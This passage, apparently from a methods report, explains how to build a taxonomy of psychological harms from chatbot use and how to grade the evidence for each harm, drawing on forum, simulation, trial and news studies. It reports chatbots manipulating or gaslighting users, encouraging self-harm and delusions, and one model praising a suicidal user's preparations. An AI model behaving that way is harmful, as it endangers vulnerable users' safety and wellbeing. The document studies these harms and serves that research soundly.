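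Zhang and colleagues also sorted cases by whether the chatbot was a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. The role depends on whether the chatbot or the user started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. Taxonomies built around malicious requests usually assume that the user started the behaviour, so cases where Replika started it are especially useful for finding gaps.

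The percentages are shares of harmful cases, so they don't mean that a third of Replika's conversations involved harassment. Users chose which screenshots to post and staged some of the scenes. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do.

The overall count is also uncertain. The researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harmful behaviour in 454, or 22.7%. They then had GPT-4o code the rest, which brought the figure for the full dataset to 29.3%. Sampling error would rarely exceed two percentage points in a sample that size, so GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely than the researchers did. This difference hardly matters for discovering a category, since a few clear cases are enough, but it would matter a lot for ranking one. The age of the data also matters more for ranking, because chatbots have changed greatly since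 March 2023.

In another forum study, the choice of forum shaped the result. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used language models to help identify 14 themes, which they grouped into five dimensions: self-regulation difficulties, autonomy and sense of control, sensemaking, social influence and risk amplification, and technical risk and psychological recovery. The largest dimension, at 38.6%, was self-regulation difficulties, which includes addiction and relapse, but many posts about addiction were to be expected because one of the two forums is named after it.

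The themes would need sorting before they could go into a harm taxonomy. The published counts add up to 1,185 posts, of which 457 fall under self-regulation difficulties. Nearly half of those, 225, belong to themes about recovery and coping, which are responses to harm. Two other themes, community moderation and policy advocacy, aren't harms. One user felt "genuinely terrified" after following experts' warnings about AI. The distress may be real, but no chatbot's behaviour caused it, so it doesn't belong in a taxonomy of harms from everyday use.

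The posts are more useful as leads. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot, and others described grief when an update changed a companion's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues noticed that users in distress often resisted being treated as irrational, which is a good reason to avoid category names that sound like diagnoses.

Reviewers can reduce the bias towards one topic by searching more widely. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI and built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from them, without starting from any earlier taxonomy. Grief over discontinued AI companions, another harm from the grid's empty row, was among the growing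 complaints.

This wider search has its own weaknesses. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They also set the filter to accept too many posts rather than too few, and about 30% of the 50 accepted posts they checked did not concern AI harm. They present the method as an early warning to be followed by other kinds of research, and it seems well suited to that.

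### Starting from published cases

Reviewers can also begin with what others have written. Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, reviewed journalism and academic work from 2024 and 2025 and identified 11 groups of harm:

- misuse of personal data and lost privacy
- manipulation of users' emotions
- unwanted sexual material
- false or misleading information
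- financial exploitation
- weaker critical thinking
- damage to relationships with other people
- language standardisation
- addiction and overdependency
- physical or psychological harm
- bias against demographic groups

The list is broad and easy to understand, and it puts critical thinking and relationships on the same level as privacy. But it mixes things a chatbot does, such as emotional manipulation, with things that happen to a person, such as overdependency. "Physical or psychological harm" could also include several of the other groups. A review like this is a good way to find harms that taxonomies have overlooked, but only if a journalist or researcher has already written about them.

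Incident databases collect individual cases. Rowe and colleagues count more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database, and an OECD monitor has catalogued more than 17,000 incidents from the news. An entry can include a date, the product's name and links to the coverage. The cases tend to be extreme. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* lists the suicide of a 16-year-old who had allegedly confided in ChatGPT.

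Reviewers who combine these databases with research can count the same case more than once. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) records news coverage of a study as a single "incident", with an explanation written by AI. If a person in that study also appeared in a newspaper, a reviewer could count the same case three times, once each from the study, the OECD entry and the newspaper.

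### What simulated users can and cannot show

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, used published cases to generate new ones. They began with 18 reports of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For every case, GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income:

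18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios.

GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, following clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. The researchers fed these messages one by one to four language models, which produced 157,054 exchanges. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 51,693 replies, about 37% of those it judged, as making harm more likely. Software grouped these replies by similarity into 15 failure patterns under four headings: escalating aggression, minimising distress, maladaptive support and enabling eating disorders.

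Some of the failures would be hard to find any other way. In one scenario, a user preparing for suicide sets the household bills to pay automatically, writes down passwords and leaves the insurance papers in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical and brave. Nobody could ethically put a suicidal person in front of an untested chatbot to see whether it would make that mistake.

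But a simulated user cannot be harmed, so the study is evidence only about how chatbots behave. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies. The study also cannot reveal new impacts, because each scenario starts from one of six known outcomes, and no variation on those 18 cases would produce a case like Daniel's.

GPT-5-mini also graded each reply separately. It was given the harm the scenario was supposed to lead to, but not the earlier messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did this to stop earlier replies from influencing the grade, but it could hide a pattern that is harmful only through repetition. Three of the 15 clusters have the same label, "minimizing emotional distress", so reviewers would need to read examples before treating the clusters as 15 separate harms. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong reports that study co-author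 Pat Pataranutaporn sees the work as a first step in the absence of better data and good studies of people.

### Evidence that is not public

Relatives and friends can report changes that users miss. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them. Users submitted 95 of the accounts, and people who knew them submitted 90. The people who knew them reported isolation more often than users did, by 53.9 percentage points, and loss of insight (failure to recognise that one is unwell) more often by 37.9 points.

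People who have lost insight are unlikely to report losing it, so a taxonomy based only on users' own accounts might leave it out. The differences between users' and relatives' accounts may have other causes too. Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases, and the relatives' form asked directly whether the person had become isolated. Nobody verified the accounts, and the researchers treat them as early signals that can't show how common such harm is.

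Donated chat logs let researchers read whole conversations and see what led up to a crisis. Replika users posted the moments they found striking, whereas six months of donated chats include the uneventful ones too. Researchers can also interview donors about what was happening offline. But people who volunteer their logs are not typical users, and they may delete whatever embarrasses them most.

Donations also tend to be too few for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen conversations is

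1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For 500 donated conversations, that is about 5%. A provider that searches a million conversations can expect to find around 100 examples. It can also compare the weeks before and after an update, or look for habits that span many separate chats, like Daniel's cancelled evenings. But outsiders usually cannot repeat the search, and the company decides what to look for and what to publish. A product's logs also don't include the people its users have stopped seeing.

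Clinical records could supply the confirmed diagnoses that Morrin and colleagues lacked. They may also show whether symptoms began before the person first used a chatbot. Records help only if a clinician asked about chatbot use and wrote down the answer, and young people often don't tell their clinicians about it. Records are a poor place to look for harms that don't send people to a doctor, such as weakened judgement.

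### Merging the lists

After using several of these methods, reviewers have several overlapping lists. Combining them isn't a new idea. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on existing taxonomies and a large collection of incidents, then refined the result in rounds. For psychological harms, the procedure can go as follows:

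1. Copy out the full definition of every code and label it as a behaviour, an impact or a context.
2. Match codes whose definitions describe the same thing, whatever their names.
3. Split any code that mixes a behaviour with an impact, or several behaviours with each other.
4. Keep the codes that match nothing, and record where each came from.
5. Add another source and repeat, until new sources stop adding entries.

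The table works through nine codes, four from Zhang and colleagues and five from Chandra and colleagues.

| Zhang and colleagues | Chandra and colleagues | Comparison | Merged entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Emotional insensitivity | Match | Behaviour: dismisses or ignores the user's feelings |
| Manipulation | Persuasive behaviour | Partial match; split both | Behaviours: disputes the user's memory or perception; uses guilt; deceives; presses for purchases. Impact: user doubts their own memory or perception |
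| Self-harm and suicide | Harmful suggestion; physiological harm | Partial match; split the first code | Behaviour: encourages or plays down self-harm. Impact: physical injury or illness |
| Infidelity | None | Unmatched | Behaviour: a romantic companion claims to have other partners |
| None | Denial of service | Unmatched | Behaviour: refuses to help or to acknowledge the problem |

Manipulation needs the most work. Zhang and colleagues define it as subtly influencing or altering a user's thoughts, feelings or actions. Their examples include gaslighting, emotional blackmail, deception and persuading users to buy things, which differ too much to share one test. A tester can see in a transcript that a chatbot tried to influence someone, but usually not whether it had any effect. Chandra and colleagues' "persuasive behaviour" covers a chatbot that insists on its own version of events until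 users doubt their perceptions. The merged list classes the insistence as a behaviour and the doubt as an impact.

The self-harm code has a similar problem because it includes messages that "lead to" self-harm, and nobody can tell from a screenshot whether a message did. After the split, a tester can record that a message encouraged self-harm without claiming that an injury followed.

Even lists designed to keep these parts separate sometimes mix them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, puts relational harms in their own part but defines one of them, "boundary violation", as chatbot behavior. Chandra and colleagues treat the user's sense of control as a context, but their example is a student who felt addicted to AI and lost self-esteem, which sounds more like an impact.

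Behaviours should be split only until each is narrow enough for people to recognise reliably. Akpinar and colleagues required this of the eight risk factors in their monitoring method, and also required that each have a plausible route to harm and be detectable in a single reply. A merged list should not adopt the single-reply condition, because it would exclude any behaviour that is harmful only when repeated.

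Some replies will still fit two entries. When a user wanted to talk about their feelings, Replika answered that it would rather not. Zhang and colleagues treat this as disregard, but it is also a refusal. Reviewers can record both behaviours, as long as they count the case only once in any total.

Infidelity, one of the unmatched codes, should stay on the list as a candidate, with a note that it comes from one forum and applies to romantic companions. Unmatched codes are easy to discard, and this one may sound absurd to anyone who has never used a companion app, but one user in the Replika study felt deeply hurt and betrayed. The code probably has no match because Chandra and colleagues' participants mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for advice.

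### When to stop

Zhang and colleagues stopped developing codes when new excerpts no longer produced any; the last 1,200 they read by hand added none. Under a common statistical rule, if something never appears in *n* random cases, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/1,200, or 0.25%, so up to about 90 of the 35,390 excerpts could still contain a kind of harm missing from the list. The rule also assumes that the coders would have recognised a new harm when they saw one, which becomes less certain once people get used to a fixed list.

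The 11 groups from Markham and colleagues can serve as a test of the two full taxonomies combined. Seven groups match existing entries well. Financial exploitation partly matches pressure to buy things, and "physical or psychological harm" is too broad to match any single entry. Chandra and colleagues mention impact on critical thinking only under over-reliance, so it should get its own entry. Only language standardisation, presumably a loss of variety in how people write, is missing from both taxonomies.

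Only one of the 11 entries was new, which suggests that the combined list is getting close to complete, but a review of publications from 2024 and 2025 may have drawn on some of the same research. A better test would be a different kind of source, such as relatives' accounts or donated logs from people who use chatbots at work. Collecting more posts from Replika users might never reveal a harm such as a worker losing the ability to write a report unaided.

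## Grading the evidence for a harm

On a merged list, one harm may be supported by a randomised trial and the next only by one Replika user's account of feeling betrayed. Reviewers should decide how they will judge evidence before they look at any particular harm. Otherwise they may accept the harms they already believe in and demand trials for the rest.

### Four levels of evidence

The levels below are a working tool, much simpler than the scales that medical researchers use. Level 1 is the strongest.

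| Level | What researchers have | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An experiment that shows a change in people | Whether the change lasts, or happens outside the experiment |
| 2 | A long-term or record-based study with a comparison group | Whether something else made the groups differ |
| 3 | Recurring reports, or a recurring pattern in conversation logs | How common the harm is, and whether the chatbot caused it |
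| 4 | Only a plausible mechanism or a simulation | Whether it happens to anyone |

A grade applies to one specific claim, so "Chatbots damage mental health" is too vague to grade. The claim "Regular ChatGPT users become less lonely if they give up AI for two weeks" reaches level 1 because *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance.

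Researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the control group gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ). This is a small effect. If the groups started out equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would end up less lonely than one from the control group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, but there was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

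Even a level 1 result can be shaky. In the trial described in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Dolan also points out that the researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

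Level 2 covers studies that follow people for months or compare their records, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. Such studies are scarce. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 papers by design and classed only one of the 36 on dependence as a long-term correlational study. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, proposes that clinicians collect transcripts from consenting patients and link them to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. A transcript alone is level 3 evidence, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. One-off surveys are also level 3, because they can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

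Level 4 includes every scripted test of a chatbot, however careful, because no real user takes part. Of the 29 papers that Diel and colleagues found on chatbots as mental health support, 18 were tests of this kind. Failure rates in scripted tests may differ greatly from those in real use. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Slingshot AI, found that a purpose-built mental health chatbot produced harmful content in up to 11.3% of simulated tests on suicide and self-harm. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which crisis resources were missing, and three mentions of self-harm that received no intervention.

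Weak evidence doesn't move up a level because there is more of it, so two hundred unverified accounts are still level 3. A good trial that finds no effect is evidence against the harm, and reviewers should record it next to the evidence in favour.

### Severity is a separate judgement

The loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial is a mild effect with level 1 evidence. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user could contribute to a death, but the evidence that this happens consists mostly of reports and logs. If reviewers combined severity and evidence in a single score, these two harms might receive about the same score, and nobody could tell which needed more research and which needed urgent protection.

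A harm may enter a taxonomy provisionally on level 3 evidence, or even level 4, if it is severe or hard to reverse and the behaviour behind it is specific enough to test for. The entry should show its evidence level and a review date. If the evidence has not improved by then, reviewers should have to argue for keeping the category.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what people will do with the category. In rough terms, acting makes sense when

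p × L > C,

where *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of acting, including the cost to people who were never at risk. Suppose reviewers see a 10% chance that some behaviour drives vulnerable users towards suicide. Writing 500 test prompts takes a few days, so 10% is plenty. Ending every conversation that mentions sadness would deprive millions of people of help they wanted, and the same 10% would be a poor reason to do it. A provisional category can therefore justify tests and record-keeping long before it justifies restrictions.

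### How studies can mislead

Distressed people seek out chatbots, which can make chatbots look like the cause of their distress. Suppose 10% of adults are lonely, and 12% of lonely adults use a companion app but only 4% of other adults do. Out of every 1,000 adults, 12 lonely people and 36 others use the app. A quarter of users are lonely, compared with about 9% of non-users, even though the app has not affected anyone.

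Following people over time helps, but it may not give a clear answer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Diel and colleagues cite a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. A third event may also cause both the distress and the chatbot use, as when a divorce leaves someone lonelier and with more free evenings to spend online.

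The choice of participants can bias a study towards or away from finding harm. Chandra and colleagues surveyed people who had had bad experiences, which biases the results towards harm. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those who depend on it most.

People also misjudge their own behaviour. Two weeks after the trial, members of the two-week group reported using AI much less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The two-week group may have exaggerated their restraint or cut down on other assistants that the data don't cover.

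Many studies also lack a comparison with what the person would otherwise have done. Daniel, the invented user, may have lost a great deal by using the chatbot if he would otherwise have gone to his weekly quiz, but nothing if he would have watched television alone. Nobody can observe how his spring would have gone without the chatbot, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate it.

A study that counts only harms can't show whether a product does more harm than good. Diel and colleagues excluded papers on benefits and warn against concluding from their review that chatbots are mostly harmful. Research on benefits often overlooks harms. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a review of 20 studies, found only three that even briefly mentioned potential harms. If a chatbot helped 50 users in every 1,000 and seriously harmed five, a trial might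 correctly report an average improvement, and a harm survey might correctly report five crises.

### What trials show about benefits

Trials of therapy chatbots usually report an effect size, *d*:

d = (average symptoms with the chatbot − average symptoms without it) / standard deviation.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. For depression, the effect size (*d*) was −0.40, where a negative number means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. This is a modest but worthwhile improvement. For anxiety it was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eight of the ten chatbots picked their replies from a prepared set, and only two generated new text as ChatGPT does, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

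The main trial of a generative therapy chatbot is more encouraging. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 210 participants a month with a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that Therabot's users improved more than those on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list get no attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from that of having something to talk to. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, add that clinicians checked all the chatbot's messages for safety, which no one does for ordinary users of ChatGPT.

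In a longer trial, new and expectant mothers with access to a generative chatbot had no less anxiety or depression over a full year, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. The chatbots and patients differed, so this doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, but it is a reason not to assume that a one-month result holds for a year. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a more informative design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone, so they could test whether the therapy adds anything to ordinary conversation with a machine.

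The evidence on loneliness depends heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews these experiments, notes that the chatbot also did better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal.

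Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia got a different result over two weeks. Nearly 300 first-year students either texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted daily with a supportive AI companion or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (SmarterArticles, *No Better Than a Notebook*, 2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The researchers caution that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful, and say the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

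These findings and Zhao and colleagues' result can all be true. An AI companion may comfort someone who would otherwise be alone, and an assistant may slightly increase the loneliness of someone who would otherwise have asked a colleague.

### What 71 news articles can show

Many of the best-known cases of chatbot harm come from the press. For the review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for reports of a psychiatric crisis linked in time to chatbot use. They found 71 articles in English and French, published between September 2025 and January 2026, on 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article for the outcome, the evidence and the language about cause.

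Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. These figures count articles, so one widely covered death could be counted many times. The search terms, which included "suicide", "psychosis" and "self harm", also made severe cases more likely to be included.

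The evidence in the articles was thin. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and police or medical records in one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation, such as an earlier illness. Five said that the chatbot "caused" the outcome, and none of them relied mainly on police or medical records.

Cases like these can't establish cause, because so many people use chatbots that some will have a crisis soon afterwards by coincidence. Hudon's *AI chatbots and mental health*, published by Open Forum, puts the number of users at more than 987 million. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 89,000 chatbot users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would add nearly 900 deaths a year, but counting news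 stories couldn't detect that increase, so the 36 cases are compatible with either possibility.

Even careful researchers can slip into causal language. Chung and colleagues state that their review cannot show causality, but they write in their discussion that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation", meaning a collapse in someone's mental health.

### Lawsuits contain allegations

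On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

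A legal complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the most damaging messages to quote. Reviewers can use it as a lead by noting the behaviour it describes and looking for the full conversation. If the complete, dated log becomes public, it may count as level 3 evidence. Lawsuits from eight states do not count as eight independent cases, because the complaints may describe the same users.

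Even a verdict decides a narrower question than whether a harm belongs in a taxonomy. The states probably don't need to prove that ChatGPT injured any particular person to win on their claim that OpenAI misled the public. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features that led to one user's distress, but the verdict does not show how many others the same features affected. A settlement is weaker evidence still, because companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

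### How concern can outrun the evidence

*Concept Creep* (2016), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, describes how psychology's concepts of harm, such as abuse, trauma and addiction, have gradually widened to cover new kinds of experience and milder ones. Haslam does not treat all of this widening as a mistake. When "abuse" came to include neglect, for example, it covered children whom the older definition had missed. But a category such as emotional overreliance could widen too far and include, for example, a widower who asks a chatbot how to word a thank-you card.

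In *Are Mental Health Awareness Efforts Contributing to the Rise in Reported Mental Health Problems?* (2023), Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews propose the "prevalence inflation" hypothesis, which suggests how such widening might do damage. Awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real disorder, but lead others to interpret ordinary distress as one. The label may then change how those people see themselves and behave. For instance, someone who decides that their nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding parties and become more anxious. Foulkes and Andrews offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

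Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found something similar among Instagram users in *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025). In one sample, 18% of users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. When Anderson and Wood prompted other users to think of their habit as an addiction, those users felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. This is level 1 evidence that talk of addiction can itself cause psychological harm, at least in the short term. The dispute over "AI addiction" raises the same concern.

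Amy Orben puts these worries in historical context in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She cites a 1941 study in which more than half of the children examined were judged severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, a new technology causes alarm, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again with few lessons from the last technology. The public moves on to worrying about something newer before the scientists have good answers. Orben mainly criticizes how researchers respond, and her argument doesn't show that any particular worry is unfounded.

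### The cost of waiting

Early warnings are sometimes right. Hudon gives the example of the drug thalidomide, where doctors reported birth defects before formal studies confirmed the danger. Bockting and colleagues argue that "we cannot afford to wait" while unregulated chatbots spread, and they call for a public register where patients, relatives and clinicians can report harm.

The comparison with thalidomide holds better for rare harms than for common ones. The limb defects the drug caused were otherwise so rare that a small cluster of cases pointed strongly to a single cause. Loneliness and depression are common, so even thousands of reports from lonely chatbot users would be much weaker evidence.

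Requiring level 1 evidence for the gravest harms, though, would mean never acting on them. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. Researchers can sometimes randomly assign people to stop using a chatbot instead, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a trial of a few hundred people would miss a rare catastrophe. Products also change quickly, so a year-long study may describe a model that its maker has since withdrawn.

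A public register would be cheap and would restrict no one, so level 3 evidence is enough to justify it. Bockting and colleagues also want independent scientists to evaluate general-purpose chatbots before release, as regulators require for medical devices. These evaluations would cost far more and would delay the chatbots' benefits as well as their harms, so they need stronger evidence.

### Wording that matches the evidence

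Writers can avoid much of the overstatement by choosing verbs that match the level of evidence.

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | "Reduced", "increased" or "caused", with the size of the effect | Giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness |
| Level 2 | "Predicted" or "later reported" | Teenagers with anxiety or depression were later more dependent on chatbots |
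| Level 3 | "People have reported" | Relatives have reported that users became isolated |
| Level 4 | "Could", or "in simulations" | In a simulation, a chatbot praised a suicidal user's preparations |
| Lawsuit | "Alleges" | Eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions |

Writers should give the number of people exposed, or say that it is unknown. They should describe what a person did or felt, and name a disorder only if a clinician has diagnosed it. If a study has a comparison group, they should say what that group did instead.

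The Star (2026) covered Folk and Dunn's survey under the headline "Lonely? Talking to an AI Chatbot will just make you lonelier, research finds". This turns an exploratory result on one of two measures into a prediction about every reader. A fairer headline would be "People who turned to chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, on one of two measures".

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) covers a paper that drew on existing research. Its headline says the chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms", but the article begins with the more careful "linked" and also mentions possible benefits, which the headline leaves out. The headline could have read "Researchers link emotional relationships with chatbots to self-harm and worse symptoms, but also to short-term relief from loneliness".

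## Dependence and attachment

People use "dependence" for at least five different things that happen with chatbots. The invented cases below show how they differ. Each person fits only one row, except that anyone who fits emotional overreliance also fits emotional reliance.

| Term | Meaning | A person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Spending a lot of time with AI | A translator works with a chatbot seven hours a day and could manage without it |
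| Practical dependence | Being unable to do certain tasks without AI | A manager writes one report a month and can no longer draft it alone |
| Emotional reliance | Turning to an AI for comfort or for help in managing feelings | A nurse tells whichever chatbot is open about a bad shift, then goes to bed |
| Attachment | A bond with one particular AI, whose loss would hurt | A retired man has a short chat with the same Replika every Sunday but takes his worries to his wife |
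| Emotional overreliance | Emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy | A student asks any chatbot, for ten minutes a day, whether she may be upset with her boyfriend, and no longer decides this herself |

Real people often combine several of these. But the manager and the student need different help, so it makes sense to measure their problems separately. The LLM-D12 questionnaire, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites, gives one score for dependence on AI for tasks and another for dependence on it as a companion.

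### Why hours and intensity make poor thresholds

Companies can easily count hours, but a limit of two hours a day would flag the translator and miss the student. It would also miss Daniel, the invented user who lost touch with his friends, because his 400 messages come to about four a day. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. Loneliness fell further among people who had had their accounts longer, but not among those who normally used it for more hours a day.

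A threshold based on intensity has a different problem, because somebody would have to decide how much comfort is too much. When someone follows an AI's advice on a factual question, researchers can call it overreliance if the advice was wrong, but comfort can't be wrong in that way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* makes this argument well, although its own definition of overreliance still lists "increasingly intense" next to compulsive, exclusive and autonomy-reducing, and would be better without that phrase.

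Compulsion, exclusivity and lost autonomy work better because each refers to something the person has lost, whether the ability to stop, other people to turn to, or their own judgement. An interviewer can ask whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, whom they used to talk to about the things they now tell the chatbot, and whether they could have made a decision without it. Exclusivity needs the most care, because a housebound widow may confide only in a chatbot simply because nobody visits her. Reviewers should count it only when someone has turned away from people who were available.

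### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, published in November 2026, looks for these signs in real conversations. Its Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 reliance behaviours, drawn from 44 papers, and 35 harms, drawn from another 69. Twenty of the harms affect the individual, ten a particular relationship and five the person's wider social life. Keeping the two lists separate let the researchers check how often reliance came with harm instead of assuming it did.

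The researchers applied the taxonomy to chat logs that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, since a character's lines are poor evidence of the user's feelings. This left 114 transcripts from 110 adults, containing 12,726 user messages. Three to five people coded each transcript independently, and a label was kept only if most of them agreed on it.

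Reliance behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%) but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 755 (61%) of the 1,243 messages with a reliance label, while the median transcript with any reliance had four such messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The table gives the number of labels for each behaviour, the number of transcripts it appeared in, and how well the coders agreed on it before discussion.

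| Reliance behaviour | Labels | Transcripts | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 | 0.80 |
| Is upset when it drops its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Takes on its emotional tone | 32 | 9 | 0.76 |
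| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Claims that only the AI understands or helps | 16 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Feels less alone | 7 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Feels no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

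α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means coders agreed perfectly and 0 means they agreed no better than chance. The median was 0.73 for reliance behaviours and 0.78 for the harms that coders found, which is respectable for such subjective material. But compulsive return, the clearest sign of overreliance, was the rarest behaviour and the one coders agreed on least. Thirteen of the 35 harms, including depression and isolation, never appeared, so it is unknown whether coders could recognise them consistently.

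The figures for the rarest codes deserve little weight. "Divorce", for example, has an alpha of 0.66 but a raw agreement rate of only 33%. Alpha cannot exceed raw agreement when both are calculated from the same decisions, so the researchers presumably used a different set of messages for each.

The logs were also short. Among the 63 donors whose logs had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. Few histories this short could have shown someone trying to stop and then returning, or losing friends over several months. The researchers may therefore have counted few cases of compulsive return only because the logs were too short to show them.

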